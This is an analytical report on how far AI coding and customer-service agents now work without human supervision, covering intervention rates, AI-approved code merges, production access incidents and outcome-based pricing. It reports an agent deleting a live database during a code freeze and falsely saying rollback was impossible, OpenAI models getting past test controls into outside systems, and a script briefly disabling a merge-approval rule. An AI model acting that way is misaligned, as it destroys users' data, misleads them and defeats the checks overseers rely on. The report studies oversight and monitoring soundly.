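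The approval figures for Claude Code are similarly ambiguous. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, a commentary on auto mode, put the approval rate for permission prompts at 93%, while Anthropic's August figure was 97%. If the two are comparable, the rejection rate fell from 7% to 3%. Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands, or people may have stopped reading commands before approving them.

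At Anthropic, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled. Together, these changes are much better evidence that the agent improved than the fall in interventions alone, because inattentive users wouldn't make it succeed more often. But Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded, and it may have missed some of the same errors as the employees.

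### What to report beside the rate

The most useful figure to report alongside the interruption rate is the number of errors found later, preferably in a random sample of work that nobody had questioned. In *SWE-chat*, code introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when people relied on the agent to write it all, compared with 0.15 when they shared the writing and 0.12 when they wrote it alone. Yet people interrupted the agent at similar rates across coding modes. The projects may have differed in other ways, but users didn't interrupt often enough to keep the extra vulnerabilities out.

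An agent's intervention rate can rise even as the agent improves, because people may give it harder tasks. Suppose people intervene on 1% of actions in easy tasks and 5% in hard ones, and hard tasks account for a fifth of all actions. The overall rate is then 1.8%. A better agent lowers the two rates to 0.8% and 4%, so users trust it with more hard tasks, which now account for three-fifths of all actions. The overall rate rises to about 2.7%.

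Users are delegating harder work. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, analyzes the use of OpenAI's Codex in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

Attention is the hardest of the three to measure, because asking people about it doesn't work well. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found through interviews and observations that users often didn't notice their own lapses in oversight. Even attentive developers may not be reading the code. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) cites earlier research in which developers found generated code difficult to review and often relied on test results instead.

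People also have more agents to watch. Johnston and colleagues report that more than 10% of Codex users ran at least three agents simultaneously at some point each week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, so they couldn't have followed all of it closely while doing anything else.

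A company could measure how closely users watch an agent by planting harmless errors, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. If users catch a tenth of the planted errors and intervene on 0.2% of actions, the agent's real error rate is about 2%, assuming there are no false alarms and the planted errors are as noticeable as real ones.

### Are agents allowed less than they can do?

The longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. They then shortened somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds throughout.

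The longest turns lengthened smoothly. Anthropic argues that they would have jumped with each release if better models had caused the growth, and takes this as a sign that users were giving existing models too little freedom.

METR's five-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic also cited, is a 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined this as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that it is not how long an agent can act alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If Opus 4.5 was five times faster, it would have finished a task that takes people five hours in about an hour, which is not far from the longest turns Anthropic observed.

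The median turn is much shorter, but this doesn't show that users were holding the agent back, because a small fix takes a short turn no matter how much freedom the agent has. A 50% success rate is also too low for most people to leave an agent alone with anything important.

The horizons have since grown. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts them at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At the same assumed speed, a 27-hour task would keep an agent running for more than five hours. Nuro's engineer has let an agent run for seven hours, but Anthropic's February figures no longer allow a fair comparison, because Claude Code has since stopped asking for approval by default.

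The exact time horizon is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though they barely changed the doubling time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so the same proportional increase can represent different amounts of progress.

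A bigger problem is that METR's main tasks, unlike much real work, are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated that by September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time, on METR's measure. That is 133 times the figure from inside OpenAI and 177 times the one from inside Google, which implies horizons of only about 12 and 9 minutes in real research work. The true gap is probably smaller, because Naam converted scores from a different index to get the 26.7 hours, and real requests may include some that nobody could fulfil. Still, it would take very large errors to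 close the gap.

Other evidence from real work suggests that people have reason to stay involved. Between January and July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully at OpenAI. Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary, but OpenAI believes its agents still need considerable steering. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested six models on the group's own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

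Anthropic's claim is probably right for well-defined tasks with a reliable automatic check, but much weaker for work in general. The right amount of freedom can vary a lot even within one job. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). A researcher who let an agent check training runs on its own but closely supervised its inference code wouldn't be giving it much less freedom than it could handle.

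## Code merged without a human reviewer at Vercel and Intercom

When an agent works without permission prompts, pull request review is often the last time a person reads its code before customers depend on it. The reviewer looks for bugs, may suggest a simpler design, and learns how the code works. In April 2026, the software companies Vercel and Intercom reported that they had let AI reviewers approve some pull requests instead. Both companies sell AI agents and want customers to trust those agents, but they also tried this on the live products their customers use.

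### Vercel's trial

Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, ran its trial on one large codebase containing its marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboards. According to *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026), the codebase gets over 400 pull requests a week, and every one used to need a person's approval. Pull requests waited 29 hours on average. Yet 52% of approvals came with no comment, and reviewers approved 18% of pull requests in under five minutes.

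Vercel's conclusion that mandatory review was "already theater" goes too far, because a reviewer who reads a small change and finds nothing wrong has no reason to comment, and five minutes is enough to check a new button color. But silent approval does seem to be common. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at an unnamed software company. The share that people silently approved stayed at about half throughout the study, while the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

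Vercel introduced its AI reviewer in three phases:

1. **Silent labels.** A language model read each pull request and labeled it high or low risk. High-risk changes affected logins, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure. Low-risk ones included styling, documentation, tests and features that were still switched off. Vercel spent about three weeks refining the model's instructions while everyone worked as before.
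2. **Visible labels.** An agent posted the label and its reasons on each pull request, and engineers could flag mistakes.
3. **Automatic approval.** The agent approved low-risk pull requests, so their authors could merge them without waiting for a colleague. High-risk ones still needed a person.

Two fixed rules overrode the model. Any change to 100 or more files counted as high risk, and certain protected files always needed a human reviewer. Vercel also decided in advance to end the trial if the revert rate passed 5.1%, three times its usual 1.7%, if it had to roll back more than 7.2 releases a week, or if the team turned against the idea.

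The model correctly labeled 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high risk. The changes it missed, 7% and 8% respectively, could have been merged without a human reviewer unless they touched a protected file.

Vercel says that an agent now reviews and merges 58% of the codebase's pull requests with no human reviewer. Counts from Vercel's trial suggest a lower figure. Low-risk pull requests didn't need a human review, but engineers got one for 43% of them anyway, so only 57% skipped it. The share of all pull requests that skipped review must have been lower, since every high-risk one needed a human reviewer. The 58% may come from the weeks after the trial or cover only low-risk changes.

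Human review of risky changes seems to have improved. Large high-risk pull requests got their first review in 9 hours instead of 24.7, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. One rollback during the trial involved an incident. The model had labeled that change high risk, and a person had then approved it.

### What zero reverts can show

Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that a person reviewed. If the unreviewed changes had the same 0.39% revert rate as the reviewed ones, we would expect about 2.6 reverts, with a 7% chance of seeing none.

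Even that overstates the evidence, because the 0.39% rests on only two reverts. The reviewed group contained 43% of the low-risk changes, so if review made no difference, both reverts would have fallen in that group about 19% of the time (0.43 × 0.43). The trial therefore doesn't show that unreviewed changes were safer, but it does rule out a large increase in reverts. Vercel puts the upper limit on the revert rate for unreviewed changes at 0.6%, about one and a half times the reviewed group's rate but well below the whole codebase's normal 1.7%.

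The reviewed and unreviewed changes may also have differed from the start, because engineers chose which changes to have reviewed. An engineer who is unsure about a change is more likely to ask a colleague to review it, which would make the reviewed group riskier. Vercel could have avoided this by sending a random half of the low-risk changes to a human reviewer.

A revert also requires somebody to notice the problem, and without a reviewer there is one fewer person who might. A security hole may go unnoticed for months. Even when engineers notice a bug, they often fix it with a further change instead of reverting.

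Not all 671 changes came from unsupervised agents. Vercel's rule covered code written by people as well as by agents, and an engineer who used an agent may have read every line before opening the pull request.

### Intercom's AI approvals

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a system that comes closer to unsupervised operation. Intercom makes customer-service software. Agents drive over 93% of the pull requests in its two main codebases, and an AI reviewer approves over 19% with no human reviewer. The AI reviewer divides its work among several smaller agents, including one that checks whether the code does what its description says and others that look for logical errors or safety problems. The reviewer does not approve large changes and tells engineers to split them up.

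Intercom extended the system after a pilot of just over 100 pull requests. In the first four weeks, 497 changes were "fully autonomous", meaning Claude wrote the code and the AI system reviewed, approved and released it. But Intercom still expects the engineer responsible for a change to watch it go live and be ready to roll it back. New code reaches customers an average of 12 minutes after merging. If the engineer watches, a person is still supervising the release, although nobody may have read the code.

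Intercom's most striking figures are its revert rates:

| | AI-written code | Human-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Backend (servers and data) | 0.53% | 5.39% |
| Frontend (what users see) | 0.22% | 2.00% |

These figures compare code by who wrote it, not by who approved it. If agents drive 93% of pull requests and the AI reviewer approves 19%, it approved at most about a fifth of the agents' work. The low revert rate for AI-written code therefore mostly reflects code that wasn't automatically approved.

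Differences in how hard the changes are could also explain much of the gap in revert rates. Suppose that engineers revert 8% of hard changes and 0.4% of easy ones, no matter who wrote them. If 2% of AI-written changes and 66% of human-written ones are hard, the revert rates are about 0.55% and 5.4%, almost exactly Intercom's backend figures. It takes an extreme split like this to explain the whole gap, but human-written changes are very likely harder on average. When agents drive nearly all the pull requests, the few that people still write by hand are probably the ones that agents struggle with.

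How reverts are counted also matters. A study by He and colleagues found that pull requests labeled as AI-written were about 6 percentage points less likely to be reverts, meaning pull requests that undo an earlier change. It didn't measure how often the AI-written pull requests were themselves undone later. An engineer can create a revert with one click, and it would count as human-written even if it removed an agent's mistake. He and colleagues also warn that changes labeled as AI-written may be safer to begin with. Intercom doesn't explain how it counted reverts.

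A broader sample shows a gap of about twofold instead of tenfold. Danjou's *AI-assisted PRs break main half as often as human ones* reports on 153,000 merges by 160 teams that use Mergify, a tool for merging code. AI-assisted changes broke the main branch 1.9% of the time, compared with 4.4% for other changes. This comparison uses a different measure and again does not adjust for difficulty.

Intercom's better evidence is that downtime from breaking code changes fell 35% while its releases doubled. This figure covers all code, whoever wrote it, so giving agents the easier work wouldn't improve it. Other improvements Intercom made over the same period may still have contributed to the drop.

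### Public code on GitHub

Outsiders can't inspect Vercel's or Intercom's private code, but they can inspect public projects on the code-hosting service GitHub. Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an index of coding agents, samples merged pull requests that agents wrote. Its main figure covers projects that belong to an organization or have at least 10 stars (user bookmarks). In May and June 2026, 44.3% of 230 such pull requests had no human reviewer, compared with 54.5% of 268 in July and August.

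If these were simple random samples, the margin of error would be about 6 points for each figure and about 9 points for the 10-point rise. The rise is only slightly larger than its margin of error, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

The mix of agents is a better explanation. Amplifying takes up to 120 pull requests per agent no matter how much each agent is used, so adding or dropping one agent can move the total:

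| Agent | No human reviewer, May–June | No human reviewer, July–August |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 12.5% | 29.3% |
| GitHub Copilot | 21.7% | 20.5% |
| Devin | 58.3% | 68.0% |
| OpenAI Codex | 61.3% | 68.0% |
| Claude Code | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Jules | 62.5% | Withheld |
| ZCode | Not included | 86.7% |

For the five agents with figures in both periods, the simple average rose only from 44% to 48%. Much of the rest of the increase probably came from adding ZCode. The figures for individual agents are even less certain, because each is based on only a few dozen pull requests.

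GitHub also doesn't record everything people do. A maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment. A project with a single developer may have no one else to review the code, whether or not an agent wrote it.

### Larger datasets disagree

Bigger samples reduce sampling error but don't settle what counts as review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend to Amplifying's. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 toward 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human-written ones. But for 40% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

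Counts of reviewed pull requests can include those reviewed only by AI. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared pull requests within the same projects and found that 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but only about 30% had one by a person, because all the reviewers were AI in 58% of the reviewed cases. Review is especially rare for newcomers' work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that about 80% of AI-co-authored pull requests from people who didn't already own code in the project merged without any explicit review.

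The largest public dataset covers open-source AI research projects, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that among accounts that use automation to submit pull requests in bulk, the share of work reviewed by people fell from about half in early 2024 to under 30% by the end of the study, or to 40% in projects that stayed active throughout. For all other accounts, the difference in human review between AI-assisted and other work disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor.

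Public data show that a lot of agent-written code merges without a recorded human review, but they don't show whether the share is rising. The trend is clearer at the company that He and colleagues studied, where the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68% between early 2024 and April 2026, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half.

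Meta has reported automatic approval on a far larger scale than Vercel or Intercom. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that had reviewed about 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000. A model first estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident. Trusted automated sources can use RADAR for changes in the safest half, while human-written changes must by default be in the safest 5%. A second model then reads the code, and a change that shows any sign of risk goes to a person.

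The changes that RADAR reviewed had a third of the revert rate of Meta's other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so Meta should expect low rates even if the AI review adds nothing, and Adams and colleagues don't present the comparison as causal. The rates also include the roughly 200,000 changes that RADAR reviewed but didn't merge, so they aren't the rates for code that skipped human review.

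### Who approved the merge?

A company can set a branch rule that blocks any merge into its main code without an approval. Until recently, such a rule was fairly good evidence that a second person had at least approved the change, even if they hadn't reviewed it closely. Since September, an approval from GitHub's AI reviewer has also been able to satisfy the rule, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. An outsider therefore needs to know whose approvals count, as well as how many the rule requires.

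The merge log can be misleading too. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examined the records of Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is technical lead. Over two weeks in October, all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding routine bot updates, had an approval from an account other than the author's. In 71 cases, the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions and left others to the agent, but nobody had recorded which.

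In late September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the approval rule ten seconds later. Anyone who checked the settings before or after would have seen nothing wrong. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from a list of people, and denying agents access to the settings. If a company did all this, its log would be good evidence that a person had approved each change, but not that the person had read it.

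Passing a compliance audit doesn't show that people review a company's code changes. Under SOC 2, a common audit of how companies protect customers' data, a company is expected to authorize, test and approve its changes in a controlled way, but a second person doesn't have to review them. Intercom brought in its auditor, Schellman, before expanding automatic approval. Intercom says they worked together to confirm that the process meets the requirements of SOC 2, HIPAA and several other standards. An audit would be a much better signpost if the auditor reported which changes had only a machine's approval and tested a sample of them. Manji expects an auditor to read the agent's approvals at Bashi AI as the technical lead's own.

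Open-source projects are easier to check. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, now lets an AI reviewer approve its maintainers' pull requests. Anyone can look up those changes and see what happened to them later.

### Which changes still need a person

The companies that have gone furthest still keep people on some of their code:

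| Company | Merged without a human reviewer | What still needs one |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel | 58% of pull requests in one codebase | Logins, payments, data integrity, security, infrastructure, protected files and very large changes |
| Intercom | Over 19% of pull requests | Large or complex changes, unless engineers split them up |
| Meta | About 332,000 changes, some with human review afterward | Code under US financial-reporting controls, open-source code and anything above a risk threshold |
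| Anthropic | Not disclosed | Entire codebases, chosen by risk |

The Anthropic entry comes from Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Clinton adds that people check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted toward riskier changes. Willison reports that an agent lands 65% of the product pull requests for Anthropic's Claude Code team, but the team still reviews critical changes by hand. The 65% may include changes that a person approved and the agent only merged.

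The share of code that agents write is an even weaker signpost. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* describes more than 1,500 agent-written pull requests that went through the company's usual review. Automated scripts had already been producing about half of Spotify's pull requests since mid-2024.

The share of pull requests merged without a human reviewer can rise even if nobody trusts agents more than before. Suppose a company merges 400 pull requests a week, all reviewed by a person. If it then has agents submit 200 small cleanups a week and approves those automatically, a third of its pull requests will have no human reviewer, although people still review the same 400.

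Lamb (2026), who helps maintain the open-source query engine DataFusion, still sees a lot of AI-generated code that is correct but solves the wrong problem, according to *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*. He wrote in December that he knew of no valuable production system that agents had built, reviewed and maintained without substantial human review. The kinds of changes that still require a human reviewer are therefore more informative than the percentage merged without one. If Vercel stopped requiring human review for changes to payments and logins, and didn't restore the requirement after an incident, that would be much stronger evidence of unsupervised operation than a rise from 58% to 70% in the share of changes merged without human review.

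## Write access to live systems, and its withdrawal after failures

Merged code doesn't affect customers until somebody releases it to production, the live software and data they depend on. An agent has write access to production if it can release code itself or change the live data directly, and it has standing access if it keeps that permission from one task to the next. Outsiders can seldom see these permissions, and tend to learn about them when an agent does damage and its owner has to explain how that was possible.

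### From reading data to changing infrastructure

The online shop could give its agent four kinds of access:

| Access | What the agent could do | How the shop would undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Read live data | Look up a customer's order | It can't take back data that has leaked |
| Change live data | Correct a price or delete an order | Restore a backup, losing any orders placed since |
| Release code | Put a new checkout in front of customers | Go back to the old version, then repair the orders that the new one mishandled |
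| Alter infrastructure | Delete a server or change who can log in | Rebuild it, unless the backups were on the same server |

The risk usually increases down the table, but not always. An agent that can read customers' card numbers and send email may do more lasting harm than one whose faulty release breaks the checkout for ten minutes.

The number of actions is a poor guide to the risk. A rough formula is

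expected damage = actions × chance of error × customers affected × hours until fixed.

Suppose one agent corrects 10,000 product descriptions a day and gets 1% wrong, and each error misleads 10 customers for six minutes. The errors cause 100 customer-hours of trouble a day. A second agent makes 10 infrastructure changes a day with the same error rate, but each error shuts out 50,000 customers for four hours. Its expected damage is 20,000 customer-hours a day, 200 times as much from a thousandth of the actions. If an agent deletes data that nobody has backed up, the damage continues indefinitely.

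The shop can reduce the last two factors without putting a person back in charge of each action. It could give the agent a copy of the database to work on, send each new release to 1% of customers first, and keep backups where the agent can't access them.

### Replit's agent deletes a live database

Replit runs a platform where people build apps by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had been building a web app with it for nine days when the agent deleted his database of executive contacts, according to an interview quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. SFist (2025) reported Lemkin's complaint that the deletion happened during a "code freeze", a period when nobody is supposed to change anything.

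The freeze seems to have been only an instruction. Replit did not yet automatically separate the development database from the live one, so the agent could still delete live data while it worked on the app.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway and found that "the rollback did work", according to a post quoted by LatestLY, so the lasting harm was small. The Stack called the affair a storm in a teacup and blamed Lemkin for believing the agent. That is fair about the damage, but it overlooks that a backup is much less useful if the owner's only information about it comes from the agent that deleted the original.

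Two days after Lemkin's first post, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He promised a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit began separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, and worked on a "planning-only" mode that lets users talk to the agent without risking their code. These measures mainly limit what the agent can access, and none requires a person to approve each database command.

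### Amazon's Kiro agent and a cloud disruption

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending, went down in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times later reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had decided to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. The newspaper said the outage lasted 13 hours.

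Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. It called the interruption brief, without giving its length, and said no customers had contacted it about the problem.

Amazon and its employees dispute the cause of the incident, but both accounts link the agent's excessive access to the engineer's permissions. According to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. They also said the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

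It is unclear whether the engineer approved the deletion. By default, Kiro asks for authorization before it acts, but users can configure which actions it may take, an Amazon spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. The engineer's broad permissions explain what the command could reach, but not whether anyone had agreed to it. A senior employee quoted by The Decoder said that engineers had "let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervention". If that is right, Kiro was repairing a live system unsupervised, but if the engineer clicked "approve", the failure was one of supervision.

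The same employee reported at least two outages, and others said the second involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first said the second incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident affected only internal systems.

Afterward Amazon introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. The peer review requirement suggests Amazon saw a wider problem than the misconfigured role it blamed, since it could have corrected the role without requiring a second person.

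An AWS outage two months earlier lasted about as long, at 15 hours, but affected far more people. It took many customers' apps offline, including ChatGPT. Amazon blamed it on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

### OpenAI's pauses and restrictions

OpenAI's withdrawals of access in 2026 mostly affected models still in training, which also run code and use tools. In July, some of its models got past the controls around a test and into other companies' systems. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, then reviewed them one by one to decide which could resume, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also cut back standing privileges in its research environment.

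In the same August post, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported the halt on September 26, six days after the start date that OpenAI later gave. OpenAI told Condon that it expected to "hit pause" again.

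On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In October, the company announced that it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

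OpenAI has also built a central halt system, described in its *Control Room*. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself goes down. It works on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher writing a stop function.

However, the 35 seconds start only after a decision. In September the monitoring system detected the problem within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. A faster switch would have saved very little of that time. OpenAI's newer rule probably matters more because it stops the job automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

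OpenAI wrote that the restrictions caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A company that accepts such setbacks probably believes its earlier controls were inadequate. But the pauses may also have had some publicity value, since lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down and outsiders couldn't check which jobs had really stopped.

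### Access that agents still have

OpenAI kept its agents on its own live systems. Before OpenAI releases a model, employees use it for real work outside the sealed research environment. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes this arrangement. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the safeguards, the model must first pass tests of its behavior and of how easily OpenAI can monitor it, and employees who use Codex must in principle turn on its reviewing agent, Auto-review.

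Most actions need no prior human approval. People still have to handle what the reviewer sends back and respond to monitoring alarms. The halt system can't undo actions.

OpenAI cut models off from the internet in training but left them connected when employees use them at work. Two of its reasons are that models in training take huge numbers of actions that nobody looks at individually, and that they haven't finished their safety training. So an employee's agent gets more access partly because an employee is there to pay attention to what it does.

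Intercom's agents go further in one respect, since they can release small changes after only an AI review, without prior human approval. An engineer is still supposed to watch each release and roll it back if necessary, so the releases are supervised as long as the engineer does this.

### Does access that survives a failure count for more?

Newly granted access is fairly weak evidence that a company trusts an agent to work alone. The company may be trying something out, may not know how much damage a mistake could do, or may have granted the access by accident, as Amazon says happened with its engineer's role.

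Write access that an agent keeps after a serious failure should generally be stronger evidence that it no longer needs supervision than access that has never been tested. After a failure, managers find out which permission the agent used and what the damage cost, and they have to answer for the next incident. Leaving the permission unchanged is then a deliberate and potentially expensive choice, which is harder to justify if the agent still needs supervision.

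Leaving a permission unchanged after a failure is informative only if the failure hurt the company that decides. A vendor whose customers bear the losses might keep a dangerous permission because removing it would make the product less convenient. A company might also keep the permission because it blames the user or considers the damage too small to act on. Lemkin got his data back and nobody complained to Amazon about Cost Explorer, so an unchanged permission would have shown little in either case.

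All three companies tightened their agents' access, though the agents remained in use in some form. By this measure, the cases count against the idea that supervision has ended for these kinds of work.

One reply is that companies always tighten controls after an accident, and that doing so may make wider autonomy possible later. Good evidence for this comes from OpenAI, which in July paused employees' access to a model built to run for long periods after it had misbehaved. Staff added new monitoring and replayed some of the situations in which the model had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored employees' access. California's freeway ban on Waymo was similarly selective, since the cars could still run without drivers on city streets.

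A withdrawal of access is weak evidence of what a company will allow a year later. But that argument could be used to dismiss any withdrawal, so it should be tested by whether the access returns and on what terms. OpenAI's long-running model returned with more automated monitoring. Its training runs resumed without internet access, so they regained only part of what they had lost.

Some restrictions reduce the need for supervision, while others add supervision. Separating two databases removes a danger that someone would otherwise have to watch for, so the owner of an app on Replit may now reasonably watch the agent less. Amazon's peer review adds supervision by putting a second person between an engineer's agent and the live system. As long as the rule stands and engineers follow it, it is direct evidence that Amazon doesn't want agents changing production unsupervised.

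## Payment by result and vendor guarantees: Fin and Devin

Some vendors now charge only when their agent produces a defined result, and a few promise compensation if it produces too little. Either practice is evidence about supervision only if the result excludes work that people did or checked.

### Who pays when the agent fails

Suppose the online shop gets 10,000 customer-service conversations a month and has an agent answer them. The vendor could charge in three ways (the seat and usage prices are invented):

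| What the shop pays for | Bill if the agent resolves 60% | Bill if it resolves 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Seats: 20 employees at $100 each | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Usage: $0.60 per conversation | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Results: $0.99 per resolution | $5,940 | $2,970 |

With seat or usage pricing, the shop pays the same whether the agent is good or bad. If the shop pays by result, the vendor's revenue halves when the agent resolves half as many conversations. The shop still bears part of the burden, because its staff have to help 3,000 more customers.

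Intercom chose to charge by result for Fin, the customer-service agent it launched in 2023. According to a case study by the payments company Stripe, a business with 1,000 service employees might eventually need only 200, so Intercom would have earned less as Fin improved if it had charged per seat. Charging per conversation didn't appeal to customers who doubted that Fin would work.

Intercom charged $0.99 per resolution by Fin, although it expected each one to cost $1.21, according to *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). That 22-cent loss comes to $220,000 per million resolutions, which a well-funded company can afford for a while. Charging by result is therefore weak evidence that an agent already works well.

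The price doesn't rule out hidden workers either. Someone who took six minutes per conversation would bring in almost $10 an hour, enough to pay for labor in many countries. Intercom's chief executive has said that Fin later reached profit margins typical of software. If true, that is better evidence against hidden workers than the price is, because a hidden workforce like Nate's would have kept costs high.

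### What counts as a resolution

Intercom counts a conversation as resolved by Fin if the customer confirms that the answer helped or doesn't ask for more help. It calls the second kind an "assumed resolution" and bills for it. A customer who gives up and buys elsewhere can therefore count the same as a satisfied one. If a tenth of Fin's resolutions came from customers who had given up, a reported resolution rate of 65% would mean that Fin had helped in 58.5% of conversations. Intercom doesn't charge if the customer explicitly asks for a person.

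Other vendors have used stricter definitions. Zendesk's older resolution plans require a conversation to stay closed for 72 hours and an AI evaluation to confirm that the agent dealt with the problem, as Tutova (2026) reports in *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service*. According to Adam Mansfield of UpperEdge, which helps companies negotiate with software vendors, Salesforce doesn't charge if the customer gives negative feedback, asks for a person or has the case escalated. He still advises buyers to get the definition and a way to dispute the count into the order form.

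An assumed resolution is better evidence of whether a person supervised the agent than of how good its answer was. The shopper may have left with a wrong answer, but none of the shop's employees joined the conversation to correct it.

### From resolutions to outcomes

On March 12, 2026, Intercom changed Fin's billable unit from the resolution to the "outcome". An outcome can be a resolution or a planned handoff, in which Fin follows a procedure the customer designed to end with a person or another workflow. Intercom charges $0.99 for either. It also bills when Fin decides whether a sales prospect meets the customer's criteria. It charges at most once per conversation, and unplanned escalations remain free.

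Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) explains that customers were giving Fin harder work, such as billing disputes and subscription changes. The customers' policies often required a person to confirm the result, so Fin could do most of the work and Intercom would earn nothing. Charging for this work is reasonable, but it means some of Fin's revenue now comes from conversations that a person finishes.

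Suppose a large retailer has 100,000 conversations a month, and Fin resolves 60,000 of them alone. The retailer then decides that Fin should collect the details of every refund request and pass it to an employee. This affects 15,000 conversations, including 10,000 that Fin used to resolve alone:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved without an employee | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Planned handoffs | 0 | 15,000 |
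| Fin's resolution rate | 60% | 50% |
| Monthly bill | $59,400 | $64,350 |

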